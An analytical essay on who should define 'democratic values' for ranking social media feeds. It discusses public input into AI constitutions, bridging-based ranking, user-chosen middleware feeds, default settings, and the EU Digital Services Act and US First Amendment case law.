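Two AI companies have gone further and asked the public about written rules that a model then applies. Their products are chatbots, but an operator that wants a codebook faces a similar task. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic trains Claude with a "constitution", a set of written principles, and the exercise produced an alternative one from public votes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public judgements with the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

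| Exercise | Who took part | What they could do | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | More than 6,000 people from 32 countries, recruited as population samples | Rate policy proposals before and after discussion | Treated the results as advice |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults, sampled to match the population on age, gender, income and geography | Vote on proposed rules and add their own | Trained a research model on the rules, then added one principle to a commercial model |
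| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all able to read English | Rank possible answers, explain their choices and write criteria | Adopted some changes, deferred some and set others aside |

In the Anthropic exercise, participants used Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can submit their own. They cast 38,252 votes in all. The organisers then had to decide which statements to keep, and they did not simply count heads. They used a formula called group-aware consensus:

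GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group 1) × P(agree with s | group 2) × …

The software groups participants by how they voted, estimates the share of each group that would agree with a statement, and multiplies the shares to get the GAC. In this exercise it found two groups, with roughly 65% and 35% of the participants. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Overall support is 69%, but the GAC is 0.27. A statement with 60% support in both groups gets 0.36 and ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if support is equal in both.

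*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That seems too harsh when one group of this size firmly opposes a rule, since the formula gives such a group something close to a veto. But it fairly describes what happens to anyone else. A religious minority that makes up 2% of the sample won't form a group of its own, and its objections will hardly change the score. If both large groups agreed that disruptive street protest is anti-democratic, the formula would favour that definition, and the protesters would lose reach even though the process was participatory. Bernstein and colleagues propose a bill of rights for cases like this. Defenders of public input can add that a chief executive or a committee of scholars could make the same mistake, and that protesters would have had less chance to argue against it beforehand.

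The organisers also shaped the result. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The team wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. It removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything it considered irrelevant, leaving 275 of more than a thousand statements. It screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilots without the screening gave poor data. It stopped adding statements once they contained 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

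Huang and colleagues are open about all this, and they think the opening statements made little difference because people submitted so many others. They are probably right, but participants have a harder time getting around limits on which answers are allowed. The team excluded the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, since no change to the constitution could make the model do so. An operator that asked "Which posts should we move down?" would likewise exclude the answer "None, show me everything in date order", which some participants may want.

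About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. When the team trained otherwise identical models on the two documents, they performed about equally on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The team had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, so it is unclear how much the public's wording affected the model's behaviour. Participants also did not decide how to resolve conflicts between principles, and the researchers left those trade-offs to the model. In the ranking formula, this would be like letting the public list the variables but not choose the weights w_k or λ.

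Anthropic made modest commercial use of the results. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports one added principle, that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, while most of the constitution stayed as it was in 2023. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that constitution with a much longer one. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had sought feedback from external experts and earlier Claude models, and that it expected to consult experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology on later versions.

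### What OpenAI asked and what it kept

OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is debatable, with four possible answers to rank for each. It did not ask participants to read its Model Spec. A language model, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time.

Some of this agreement may come from the ranker's earlier training and not from the Spec. OpenAI points out that it had previously trained the ranker on data about human preferences, which probably affected how the ranker interpreted the Spec. The gaps were also concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An operator that wants a definition of "anti-democratic" would be working mostly with political content, so the average across all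 topics is a poor guide to the level of agreement it would find.

Where people and the ranker disagreed, researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OpenAI says changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to pass. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a second-hand account, the two preferences OpenAI did not adopt concerned politically tailored content and erotica for adults.

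A decent argument for refusing the first is that participants judged single answers, and someone who sees one harmless piece of tailored political writing can't see what a million such pieces would do to an election. OpenAI makes this point about its study design and concludes that larger changes need more deliberation and expert input. But this is at least as good an argument for giving participants the missing information and asking again as it is for leaving the decision with the company. OpenAI also didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, which Turn2us did with its second survey, and it lists this among the study's limitations.

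In a follow-up study, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) investigated why the same participants had preferred some answers. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and added their own. The cleaned data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. In a test with 982 people, the answer that scored higher on these criteria matched an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons. Crowd-written rules can apparently predict a group's overall preferences much better than those of any one member.

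How the ratings were combined also mattered. In the full version, a criterion's contribution is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average of 4 from 16 people therefore gets 4 × 2 = 8, the same as a criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 8 and nobody else saw. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant perspectives in the sample. An operator could adapt either version to posts, but would have to choose between giving weight to criteria that only one person rated and dropping many of them.

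### Advice and control

All of these companies could ignore what participants told them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes aligning a system with people's preferences from collective control over it. Control depends on who participates at which stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input influences the outcome. The companies kept nearly all the power to decide how much influence that input had. One principle about disability is a real change to a widely used product, but the participants had no way to require another.

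Companies have reason to keep the final say, because they answer to courts and regulators for what their systems do and a panel does not. This justifies a power to refuse unlawful or dangerous proposals, but not the freedom to drop a proposal merely because it would cost the company money. An operator that keeps this freedom can't claim that the public wrote its definition. Alexandrova and Fabian have a similar worry about participatory projects in general, which can make their initiators appear to have legitimacy they lack.

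Cost is another reason companies consult so few people so rarely, and some researchers hope to reduce it with AI. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a public platform on which AI agents, each set up with one person's views, deliberate on that person's behalf. This could include millions of people who would never give up a weekend to deliberate in person. But much of the appeal of a mini-public is that people who sit through the evidence may change their minds, and an agent can revise its position without changing its owner's mind.

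### Asking users without defining the term

Facebook tried a much more limited form of public input in 2020. It asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and let them decide what those phrases meant. That November, Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the *New York Times* that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. The company trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and ranked those posts lower.

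The approach is appealing because respondents, rather than experts writing a codebook, decide what counts as harm. A user who thinks rudeness matters more than disrespect for courts can answer accordingly. But the average of such answers is hard to interpret. If half the respondents call a post about abortion bad for the world because it opposes abortion, and others say the same of a post that defends it, the training data marks both posts as bad without recording why. An author who loses reach also has no rule to check her post against. Alexandrova and Fabian make a similar complaint about life-satisfaction surveys. Defenders call these surveys democratic because respondents apply their own standards, but nobody asked the respondents whether the question was the right one.

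Facebook gave up the original version because use fell, not because of any of this. According to the newspaper, the test reduced the kind of content that users objected to, but the fall in use led the company to adopt a milder version that moved such posts down less and did not reduce visits. Users had in effect supplied the ratings r_k, but the company still chose λ and set it low enough that visits did not fall. Any public definition could be weakened in the same way if the public has no say over how much it counts.

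### Ranking by agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking also works without a written definition, but it treats disagreement differently. Aviv Ovadya, a technology researcher, proposed it under that name in 2022. It ranks content higher when people on both sides of a divide, such as supporters of opposing parties, approve of it, and lower when only one side does. Group-aware consensus applies the same idea to statements in a survey.

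X uses a version of it for Community Notes, explanations that volunteers attach to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate whether a note is helpful, and the software fits a model of roughly this form to their ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater u tends to be, and f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from past ratings. The product f_u · f_n is large when the rater and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that shared viewpoints can't explain, and X mainly uses that number to decide whether to show a note.

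As a simplified example, let raters on the left have f_u = 1 and raters on the right f_u = −1, with μ = 0.5 and i_u = 0. Everyone on the left rates note A at 1 and everyone on the right rates it at 0, which fits i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5. Both sides rate note B at 0.8, which fits i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0. If 90% of the raters are on the left, A has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.8. Bridging still ranks B higher because its i_n is higher, so one side can't get a note ranked first just by having more raters.

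Using this method for a feed would spare the operator the argument over eight variables, but the operator would still have to choose, for example, which reactions count as approval and which divide to bridge. If the software infers the divide from behaviour, it may find one between sports fans and everyone else, or miss a conflict that matters deeply to a small group. The method also assumes that people rate honestly and that what both sides approve of is good for democratic life. The second assumption fails in some important cases. Supporters of both parties may enjoy an attack on an unpopular minority. And when one side refuses to believe that it lost an election, its supporters will rate an accurate report of the count poorly, so the report will rank below posts both sides like, such as recipes.

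A low bridging score also doesn't mean that a post is anti-democratic. An opposition politician who criticises the government fairly and factually will please her own side and annoy the other, and the formula can't distinguish her post from an equally divisive insult. Ranking by agreement gives her a reason to criticise the government less, although telling voters what it is doing wrong is a large part of an opposition's job in a democracy.

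## The case for letting each user choose

A definition written by citizens still applies to people who disagree with it, and so does a bridging score. Defenders of user choice think that a feed doesn't need a single definition. One person can move hostile posts down and another can leave them where they are, without either having to persuade the other about what democracy means.

Letting each user choose answers two complaints against the other views. A user can hardly object that a stranger's values govern her feed if she picked the values herself. An author whose post loses readers also has a weaker complaint, because nobody owes her an audience and each of those readers decided not to see posts like hers. Choice also comes closer to real consent than any of the earlier feed experiments did.

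### Ranking by a third party

Few people want to write a ranking formula, so most versions of the idea rely on middleware, third-party software that sits between a platform and its users. A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama brought the idea wide attention in 2020, according to *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024). Users would choose among competing providers, which could include a civil rights organisation or a newspaper, and could combine several.

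Fukuyama (2021) argues in *The Future of Platform Power* that large platforms' power to amplify or silence political speech is dangerous whoever holds it. He asked readers who wanted platforms to protect democracy how they would feel if a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch controlled Twitter. Elon Musk bought the company the following year. Fukuyama also thinks middleware is more likely than content rules to become law in the United States, because it doesn't obviously favour either party.

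Middleware normally needs the platform's cooperation, and Hogg and colleagues report that most large platforms have not embraced it. A browser extension doesn't need the platform's consent because it reorders posts on the user's own computer, as in the field experiment on X. But an extension that only reorders posts can't retrieve the ones the platform left out, and such extensions don't work in the phone apps where most people use social media.

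### Feeds with adjustable values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built an extension for X that offers 78 values. They began with 145 values from six published lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a taxonomy of what Reddit communities care about. They dropped 34 that a model couldn't sensibly score from a single post, then merged values that tended to occur in the same posts. They dropped "Diversity of Content" because diversity is a property of a whole feed, so someone who thinks democracy depends on hearing from several sides couldn't ask for that directly.

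The extension silently scrolls through the user's feed to collect about 70 posts. A language model then rates each post 0, 1 or 2 on every value the user has selected, and the extension computes

score = Σ w_v · r_v

where r_v is the rating on value v and w_v is a weight between −1 and 1. If a user sets "Wisdom" at 1 and "Spam, Reposts, Bots" at −0.5, a post rated 2 on the first and 1 on the second scores 1.5. The user controls every weight. Predicted engagement doesn't appear in the formula, although it has already influenced which 70 posts are available to rank.

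Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people, ten of whom preferred the full library of values to a single list. One participant found a lot of politics in his reranked feed, had to work out which of his settings might have caused it, and changed them. In an experiment with 257 people, 44 had the full library and the rest had one of the six lists. Those with the full library used nearly half of its values on average.

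Sixteen values received average weights clearly different from zero both in the full library and in the single lists. People wanted more posts that were cheerful, useful, wise or accurate, and less spam and "restraint". None of the sixteen is about elections, courts or political violence. This suggests that people given a general set of controls may use them to make a feed more pleasant and informative, which won't necessarily make it safer for elections. It doesn't show that users are indifferent to democracy, because the library wasn't designed around it.

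*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested whether users could recognise the feeds they had designed, which Kolluri and colleagues did not do. It used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Participants saw two unlabelled feeds made from their own X posts, one in X's order and one ranked by values, and had to identify the values-ranked feed. Guessing would succeed half the time.

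In the first study, 141 people compared feeds ranked by a single value that a questionnaire had identified as important to them. They chose correctly in 76.1% of trials. The rate was 89.7% for "caring" but only 47.1%, the lowest of the 19 values, for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others. In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one.

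Users can tell that a simple setting has an effect, but with several settings they pick the wrong feed nearly 40% of the time. This weakens the argument from consent, because someone who can't tell whether her settings are working can't easily correct a model that misinterprets them. Recognising a feed is also different from preferring it. Each participant used the system for a single session, so the study's results don't establish whether people would keep their settings for a month.

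### Choice in everyday use

Bluesky, a social network with about 45 million users, has let anyone publish a custom feed since 2023. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, call this the first large-scale example of middleware for feeds. They analysed 88,302 custom feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them, along with two developers of feed-building tools.

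Bluesky doesn't publish how many people view a feed, so Zhou and colleagues counted likes as a substitute for subscriptions. Only 49,069 feeds had any likes. The median among those was three, and 121 had more than a thousand. The feeds had about 1.32 million likes in total, against 31.8 million active accounts, so even if every like came from a different person, only about 4% of accounts would have liked a custom feed. Actual use may be higher, since people can read a feed without liking it, but most users don't seem to have made much use of the choice.

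The people who make these feeds are unpaid hobbyists, and most of their feeds select posts by keyword. Keyword matching can find posts about an election, but it can't separate a threat against a poll worker from a post condemning the threat. The feeds are also less independent than their number suggests, because a single tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of them in 2024. A market could produce better feeds if somebody paid for them, and Fukuyama's group thought that would require regulation forcing platforms to share advertising revenue.

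A second field study suggests that users might not choose the feeds that most reduce hostility. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 1.5 degrees, about as much as in the earlier X experiment. They had no significant effect on support for partisan violence.

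People with the alternative feeds also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Of the five feeds, the one that added news from credible and politically varied outlets reduced an index of polarization the most, by 0.044 standard deviations, but it also lowered the experience score the most, by 0.068. Another feed, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced polarization almost as much without significantly lowering satisfaction. A less hostile feed can therefore be acceptable to its users, but an operator can't assume that they will pick the one that reduces polarization most. Stray and colleagues assigned the feeds, so their results don't show which ones participants would have chosen.

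### People who never chose the feed

Suppose thousands of people read posts claiming that a county clerk stole an election, and a few of them threaten her. The clerk can set her own feed to hide such posts, but her attackers will still see them, and she may get less warning. User choice works well when a post mainly affects the person reading it, but badly when the harm falls on somebody else, who doesn't control the reader's settings.

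The people most drawn to hostile content may also be the least likely to filter it out. In an invented example, 1,000 users can each turn on a filter that removes every hostile post from their feed.

| Group | Users | Hostile posts per user each week | Total seen | Users who opt in | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light consumers | 800 | 5 | 4,000 | 640 | 3,200 |
| Heavy consumers | 200 | 80 | 16,000 | 10 | 800 |
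| Everyone | 1,000 | | 20,000 | 650 | 4,000 |

The operator could truthfully announce that 65% of users had turned on the filter, even though the filter would have removed only 20% of exposure. If heavy consumers had opted in at the same 80% rate as light consumers, exposure would have fallen by 80%. The reduction depends on the opt-in rate weighted by how much of the filtered content each person would otherwise see.

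The example assumes that a minority of users sees most of the misleading or untrustworthy content, and that this minority would refuse a filter. Stray and colleagues cite several studies which found that most users rarely encounter such content, which fits the first assumption. None of the experiments with adjustable values measured whether the minority would refuse a filter. The reduction in harm may also differ from the reduction in exposure, because heavy consumers may hold opinions that another post won't change, or may include the few people who act on what they read.

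Three of the four published responses to Fukuyama's proposal argued that middleware would not stem toxic content and might make the problem worse. Fukuyama concedes much of this. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal Middleware Could Give Consumers Choices Over What They See Online*, he expects some providers to spread fake news deliberately. He also agreed with the misinformation researcher Kate Starbird that competing filters could deepen echo chambers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Progress Toward Re-Architecting Social Media to Serve Society*.

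Fukuyama's main reply is that neither a government nor a company may legitimately use its power to suppress such speech, even when it endangers democracy. He says the aim should be to stop large platforms from amplifying it artificially. This is a serious argument against removing posts but a weaker one against changing a ranking. An operator that stops pushing a hostile post up the feed hasn't suppressed it, only stopped the amplification Fukuyama objects to. His argument therefore gives the operator a reason to change the ranking for everyone, including users who never asked for a change.

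Another reply is a lighter form of middleware, which Fukuyama came to favour. Platforms would still remove criminal incitement and graphic violence for everybody, and outside providers would handle political content. The clerk would then have some protection that didn't depend on her attackers' settings. But somebody has to decide which posts count as political, and Fukuyama calls that line "fraught". The claim that she stole the election would probably count as political, so each reader could choose to see more of it.

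Defenders of choice can also argue that one person's settings may benefit others. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which less polarized users liked and shared less polarizing content, so a user who opts in may improve the feeds of friends who don't. If enough people used such feeds, politicians and journalists might change what they post. Neither effect would appear in the table above, and the six-month experiment couldn't measure them because it changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of each platform's users.

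### What a default decides

The most practical reply is to turn the filter on for everyone and let people turn it off. Suppose that 90% of the light consumers and 60% of the heavy ones among the same invented users leave it on. The filter then removes 13,200 of the 20,000 posts, or 66%. Nearly all of the gain over an opt-in filter comes from heavy consumers who would never have opted in but don't bother to opt out.

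For users who never change the settings, whoever sets the default chooses the definition of democratic values. This is true even if the operator leaves every control at zero. In *Value Alignment*, posts with equal scores stay in the platform's order, so a user who doesn't move any sliders gets the engagement feed. Ordering posts by date or filtering them by the eight survey variables would also be a default.

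Requiring everyone to choose at sign-up would avoid a preset answer, but somebody would still write the list of options and decide what comes first. Alexandria first shows new users five values that the researchers picked with a clustering method. One of the five, "Knowledge, Informativeness", became the most used value in the full library. It might have been popular anyway, but Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that these first five may influence what people choose later. They also leave open whether a steering committee should control additions to the library or whether anyone should be able to contribute.

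*Value Alignment* suggests limiting how far a user's setting for a value can differ from what the rest of the population chooses, so that nobody can completely silence competing values. This could stop a user from filling her feed with hostility, but it would also override her choice, and someone would have to set the limit. The more an operator restricts choice to protect other people, the more it needs the kind of justification that user choice was supposed to make unnecessary.

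Offering the controls doesn't relieve the operator of that task. *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (2026) discusses a warning that large technology companies must not be absolved of their responsibility to defend democracy, and asks why platforms that acted against disinformation after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 don't always do so. A good default would at least be visible, easy to switch off, and defined in words users can understand. Those features would make it easier to justify than a hidden rule, but they would also prompt more people to switch it off, perhaps including the heavy consumers who made it effective by leaving it on.

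## The case that platform companies have no standing to decide

On today's large platforms, the company chooses the default ranking. Some critics think that a company has no right to apply a definition of democracy to other people's posts, however good the definition is. Some of them think nobody should rank lawful political speech this way, while others want public authorities to set the rules.

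Both camps start from the companies' lack of a democratic mandate. Users can't vote out the owner of X. They accept the terms of service, but the company can change those terms, and anyone who leaves loses touch with the people who stay. The company also has money at stake, as Facebook had when it weakened its "bad for the world" ranking. Defenders of the companies reply that nobody expects a newspaper editor to get a mandate before choosing a front page. That comparison is fair for a small service with many rivals, but weaker for a platform that sorts what hundreds of millions of people write to one another.

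### Demoting lawful opinions

Most of the speech that the eight survey variables cover is lawful, so demoting it differs from removing a death threat, which is unlawful almost everywhere. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court protected even the advocacy of violence, unless the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Opposition to bipartisan cooperation is an ordinary political opinion. A socialist or a libertarian may sincerely believe that deals between the two main parties are what is wrong with the country. An operator that moves that person's posts down but leaves posts praising compromise where they are has taken a side in the argument. The list favors people who value cooperation between the parties over people who reject it, even though it treats Democrats and Republicans alike.

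Scale makes this worse because a classifier repeats its mistake on every similar post, whereas an editor's misjudgement affects one newspaper. If a platform carried 100 million political posts a day and its model wrongly flagged 1% of them, a million posts a day would lose readers.

People would mostly not find out that their posts had been downranked. Someone whose post disappears can complain, but a downranked post's author sees only that few people replied and can't tell whether software moved it or readers were bored. Readers rarely notice downranking either, a point Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, takes from the field experiment on X.

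Danny Mekić, a doctoral student in the Netherlands, discovered in 2023 that X had made his account harder to find after he shared criticism of a proposed EU law on child abuse material. X later blamed a mistake by an automated system. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had failed to give him the explanation that European law requires. Mekić noticed the restriction and was able to take on a lawsuit, which most people who post on the platform could not do.

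The usual reply is that every ranking demotes something. Jia and colleagues accept that any algorithmic feed poses risks to freedom of expression and point out that no platform can show all posts. If a user reads 100 of the 1,000 posts available to her, she misses 900 under any ranking rule, so the objection can't be to demotion itself.

Critics can still object to the reason for demotion. Date order moves a post down because it is old, and engagement ranking does so because few people will click on it. Neither rule requires the company to judge the author's politics. This narrower objection still holds even though engagement ranking can also move political opinion, as it did in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. A company that demotes a post as anti-democratic claims to be a competent judge of the opinion in it, so its intention matters to its standing, even if it may not matter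 to an author who loses readers.

Someone who wants no such judgement has to accept some other ranking rule. Ordering posts by date gives the most space to whoever posts most often. An operator could instead demote all politics, which takes no side but probably hurts a challenger without an advertising budget more than a well-known incumbent. Bernstein and colleagues mention that TikTok wanted to be "the last happy corner of the internet" and that Meta did not aim to amplify political content on Threads, its rival to X. Meta abandoned this approach in January 2025 and began to show more political posts again.

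### Hostility as a by-product of equality

Kreiss and McGregor, communication scholars at the University of North Carolina, make a different criticism of a democracy score in *A review and provocation* (2023). They object to research that treats polarization as a central threat to democracy. They argue that political identities roughly match social groups, such as racial and religious ones, which have unequal power. When a less powerful group demands equality, it threatens the status of more powerful groups, and many of their members respond with hostility. This increases polarization, so some of it may be a by-product of a country becoming more democratic.

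Their main example is Black Lives Matter, which three activists started as a hashtag in 2013 and which grew into protests across the United States. The movement provoked an intense backlash but also changed minds. Research that Kreiss and McGregor cite found white Democrats and white Republicans further apart on race than perhaps ever before, largely because the Democrats had become more favourable to Black Americans. This counts as deterioration on a measure of polarization, but Kreiss and McGregor call it a good thing in a democracy premised on equal rights. They add that the less polarized past researchers use for comparison coincided with authoritarian white rule in the South, which both parties generally upheld.

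The feeling thermometer records how cold a person feels towards a party, but not why. A Black voter may give a party that she thinks wants to keep her from voting the same score that a white supremacist gives a party that defends her vote. In Crooked Timber's *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024), an exchange among researchers, one participant makes the related complaint that people sometimes use the word "toxicity" to "avoid hard debates about democratic governance".

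Suppose social media had existed in Alabama in 1963. A civil rights supporter writes that the politicians who run the state are a disgrace and that no decent person should befriend anyone who votes for them. A supporter of segregation writes politely that tempers are too high and both sides should let the state settle the matter in its own time. A rater who followed the eight variables would probably mark the first post down for partisan animosity and social distance and find little wrong with the second, even though its author is defending a system that kept most Black citizens from voting.

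Losing reach could do lasting damage to a movement. Kreiss and McGregor cite evidence that use of the Black Lives Matter hashtag led to more press coverage of police brutality, which drew politicians' attention. A rule that ranked angry posts lower would weaken this process at its first step. They don't estimate how large the effect would be, and the feed experiments measured readers' feelings, not what happened to the causes the posts promoted.

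Jia and colleagues concede that anger at injustice may be appropriate and that protest is a critical part of political discourse, which is one reason they want a feed to balance several values. They also warn that a language model may misread how a particular community talks, and that the effects may be uneven across communities. Bernstein and colleagues ask, but do not answer, when an operator should downrank speech that increases animosity and when it should amplify that speech. To answer, the operator would have to decide which anger is justified, and a company is poorly placed to make that judgement.

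Leaving engagement ranking alone isn't clearly better for protesters, though. Bernstein and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argued that marginalized groups need "counterpublics", spaces of their own where they can gather and find a voice. Engagement ranking can help like-minded people find each other, but it also makes people who want to harass them more visible. Kreiss and McGregor note that platforms may also have helped scattered white nationalists organize.

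Kreiss and McGregor also want platforms to keep making political judgements. They want platforms to be "solving for democracy, not polarization", and they refuse to equate Black Lives Matter with Stop the Steal, the campaign to overturn the 2020 presidential election. An operator that followed them would treat equally angry posts differently depending on the cause each post supported. Free-speech critics don't want a company to make that kind of judgement. They object that the eight-variable score favours one side, while Kreiss and McGregor would object that it treats the sides alike. An operator can't meet both objections by adjusting the weights. It could meet both by not using the score, but Kreiss and McGregor would still expect it to act against movements that attack democracy.

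### The duty to assess risk in the European Union

European Union law already sets some terms. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to identify and assess "systemic risks" from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms, every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections or public security; and harm to such things as public health and children.

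Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. These measures can include changing how the feed ranks posts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

An operator could present a democracy score as a measure under Article 35. But freedom of expression is one of the fundamental rights in Article 34, so the operator would also have to assess how the score affects lawful speech, probably before switching it on. Neither article requires the operator to adopt such a score or defines anti-democratic content. Quaritsch (2026) observes in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?* that the Act doesn't even define systemic risk in general and only lists categories.

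The Commission filled in some of the detail in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which concern elections. It asks platforms to consider the following for their recommender systems:

- giving users meaningful choices and controls over their feeds;
- making election disinformation less prominent by clear and transparent methods, for instance when fact-checkers have found a deceptive post to be false;
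- limiting the spread of deceptive AI-generated content;
- inviting outsiders to test the system for bias and manipulation.

Depending on the risks, the measures should start between one and six months before an electoral period and last at least a month after the vote. Platforms may keep some in place at other times if they consider the effect on fundamental rights. This is much more specific than the Act, but it deals mainly with false, deceptive or illegal material, which does not include an author's truthful statement that she despises the other party.

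The Commission also wants platforms to show during elections that their moderation doesn't affect the equality of candidates or disproportionately favour certain polarised views. An even-handed score could fail this test. Suppose two candidates start with equal reach, and the model flags 40% of the first candidate's posts and 10% of the second's. If each flagged post loses half its readers, the first candidate loses 20% of her reach and the second loses 5%. The first candidate's share of their combined audience falls from 50% to about 46%. The operator could remove the gap only by applying a stricter standard to the second candidate's posts, which would also be unequal treatment. The guidelines don't specify whether equality means applying the same standard to both candidates or reducing their reach by the same proportion.

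Companies and campaigners have been filling the gap. Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, interprets the duty in *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*. The Commission's guidelines refer platforms to recommendations from Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy. The two groups later reviewed the platforms' own reports in *From First to Second Iteration*. Their four benchmarks included how broadly a company understood civic discourse and whether it blamed its own design or other people's misuse.

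Regulators have so far mostly enforced the DSA without defining what is good for civic discourse. Quaritsch finds the Act's record in the recent Romanian, German and Polish elections sobering, partly because outsiders still can't see enough of what happens on platforms to judge whether the platforms' measures work. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for deceptive blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and restrictions on researchers (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). None of these findings required the Commission to decide what is good for civic discourse.

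The EU has since intervened more directly in ranking. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported the demand on November 6. Going by the headline, the complaint is about how the feed draws people in, not about anyone's politics. Four days later the Commission published a draft revision of its election guidelines, partly to make recommender systems safer. The European Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* gave people until November 23 to send in "relevant experience and expertise". Thirteen days of written comments involves the public far less than a mini-public would.

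### Curation as speech in the United States

A similar American law would have to comply with the First Amendment, which restricts how government may regulate speech. Texas tested those limits in 2021 with a law based on the free-speech objection. It forbade the largest platforms to "censor" posts because of their viewpoint. Its definition of censorship included reducing a post's visibility, so a feed that demoted posts for opposing bipartisanship would probably have broken the law.

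The Supreme Court considered this law and a similar one from Florida in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), after both were challenged by NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google. The justices sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined the full range of services the laws covered. But in a passage that a majority joined, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as an editor does. A state therefore can't change the mix of posts merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues regarded this passage as non-binding.

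*Moody* gives companies strong legal protection against the government, but it doesn't give them authority over users. A newspaper's right to publish an editorial doesn't oblige anyone to agree with it. Someone who thinks companies lack legitimacy can accept the ruling and still object to companies scoring posts on democratic values.

The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards of the platform's own. Oddly, this means a feed with an explicit definition of democracy may have firmer protection than one that only maximises engagement, because the definition is more clearly the company's own message. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether any human has made an expressive choice if an owner simply tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool determines what that means. A detailed codebook would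 help the company on this point, since people wrote the rules that the model applies.

In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are its own expression, the law that shields platforms from liability for other people's content doesn't cover them. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a dangerous challenge from her feed. In September 2025 an appeals court in California left in force most of a state law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, because whether such a feed is expressive depends on how it works. A company that claims a democracy score as its speech may therefore have to defend its recommendations in court.

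### A government's definition of neutrality

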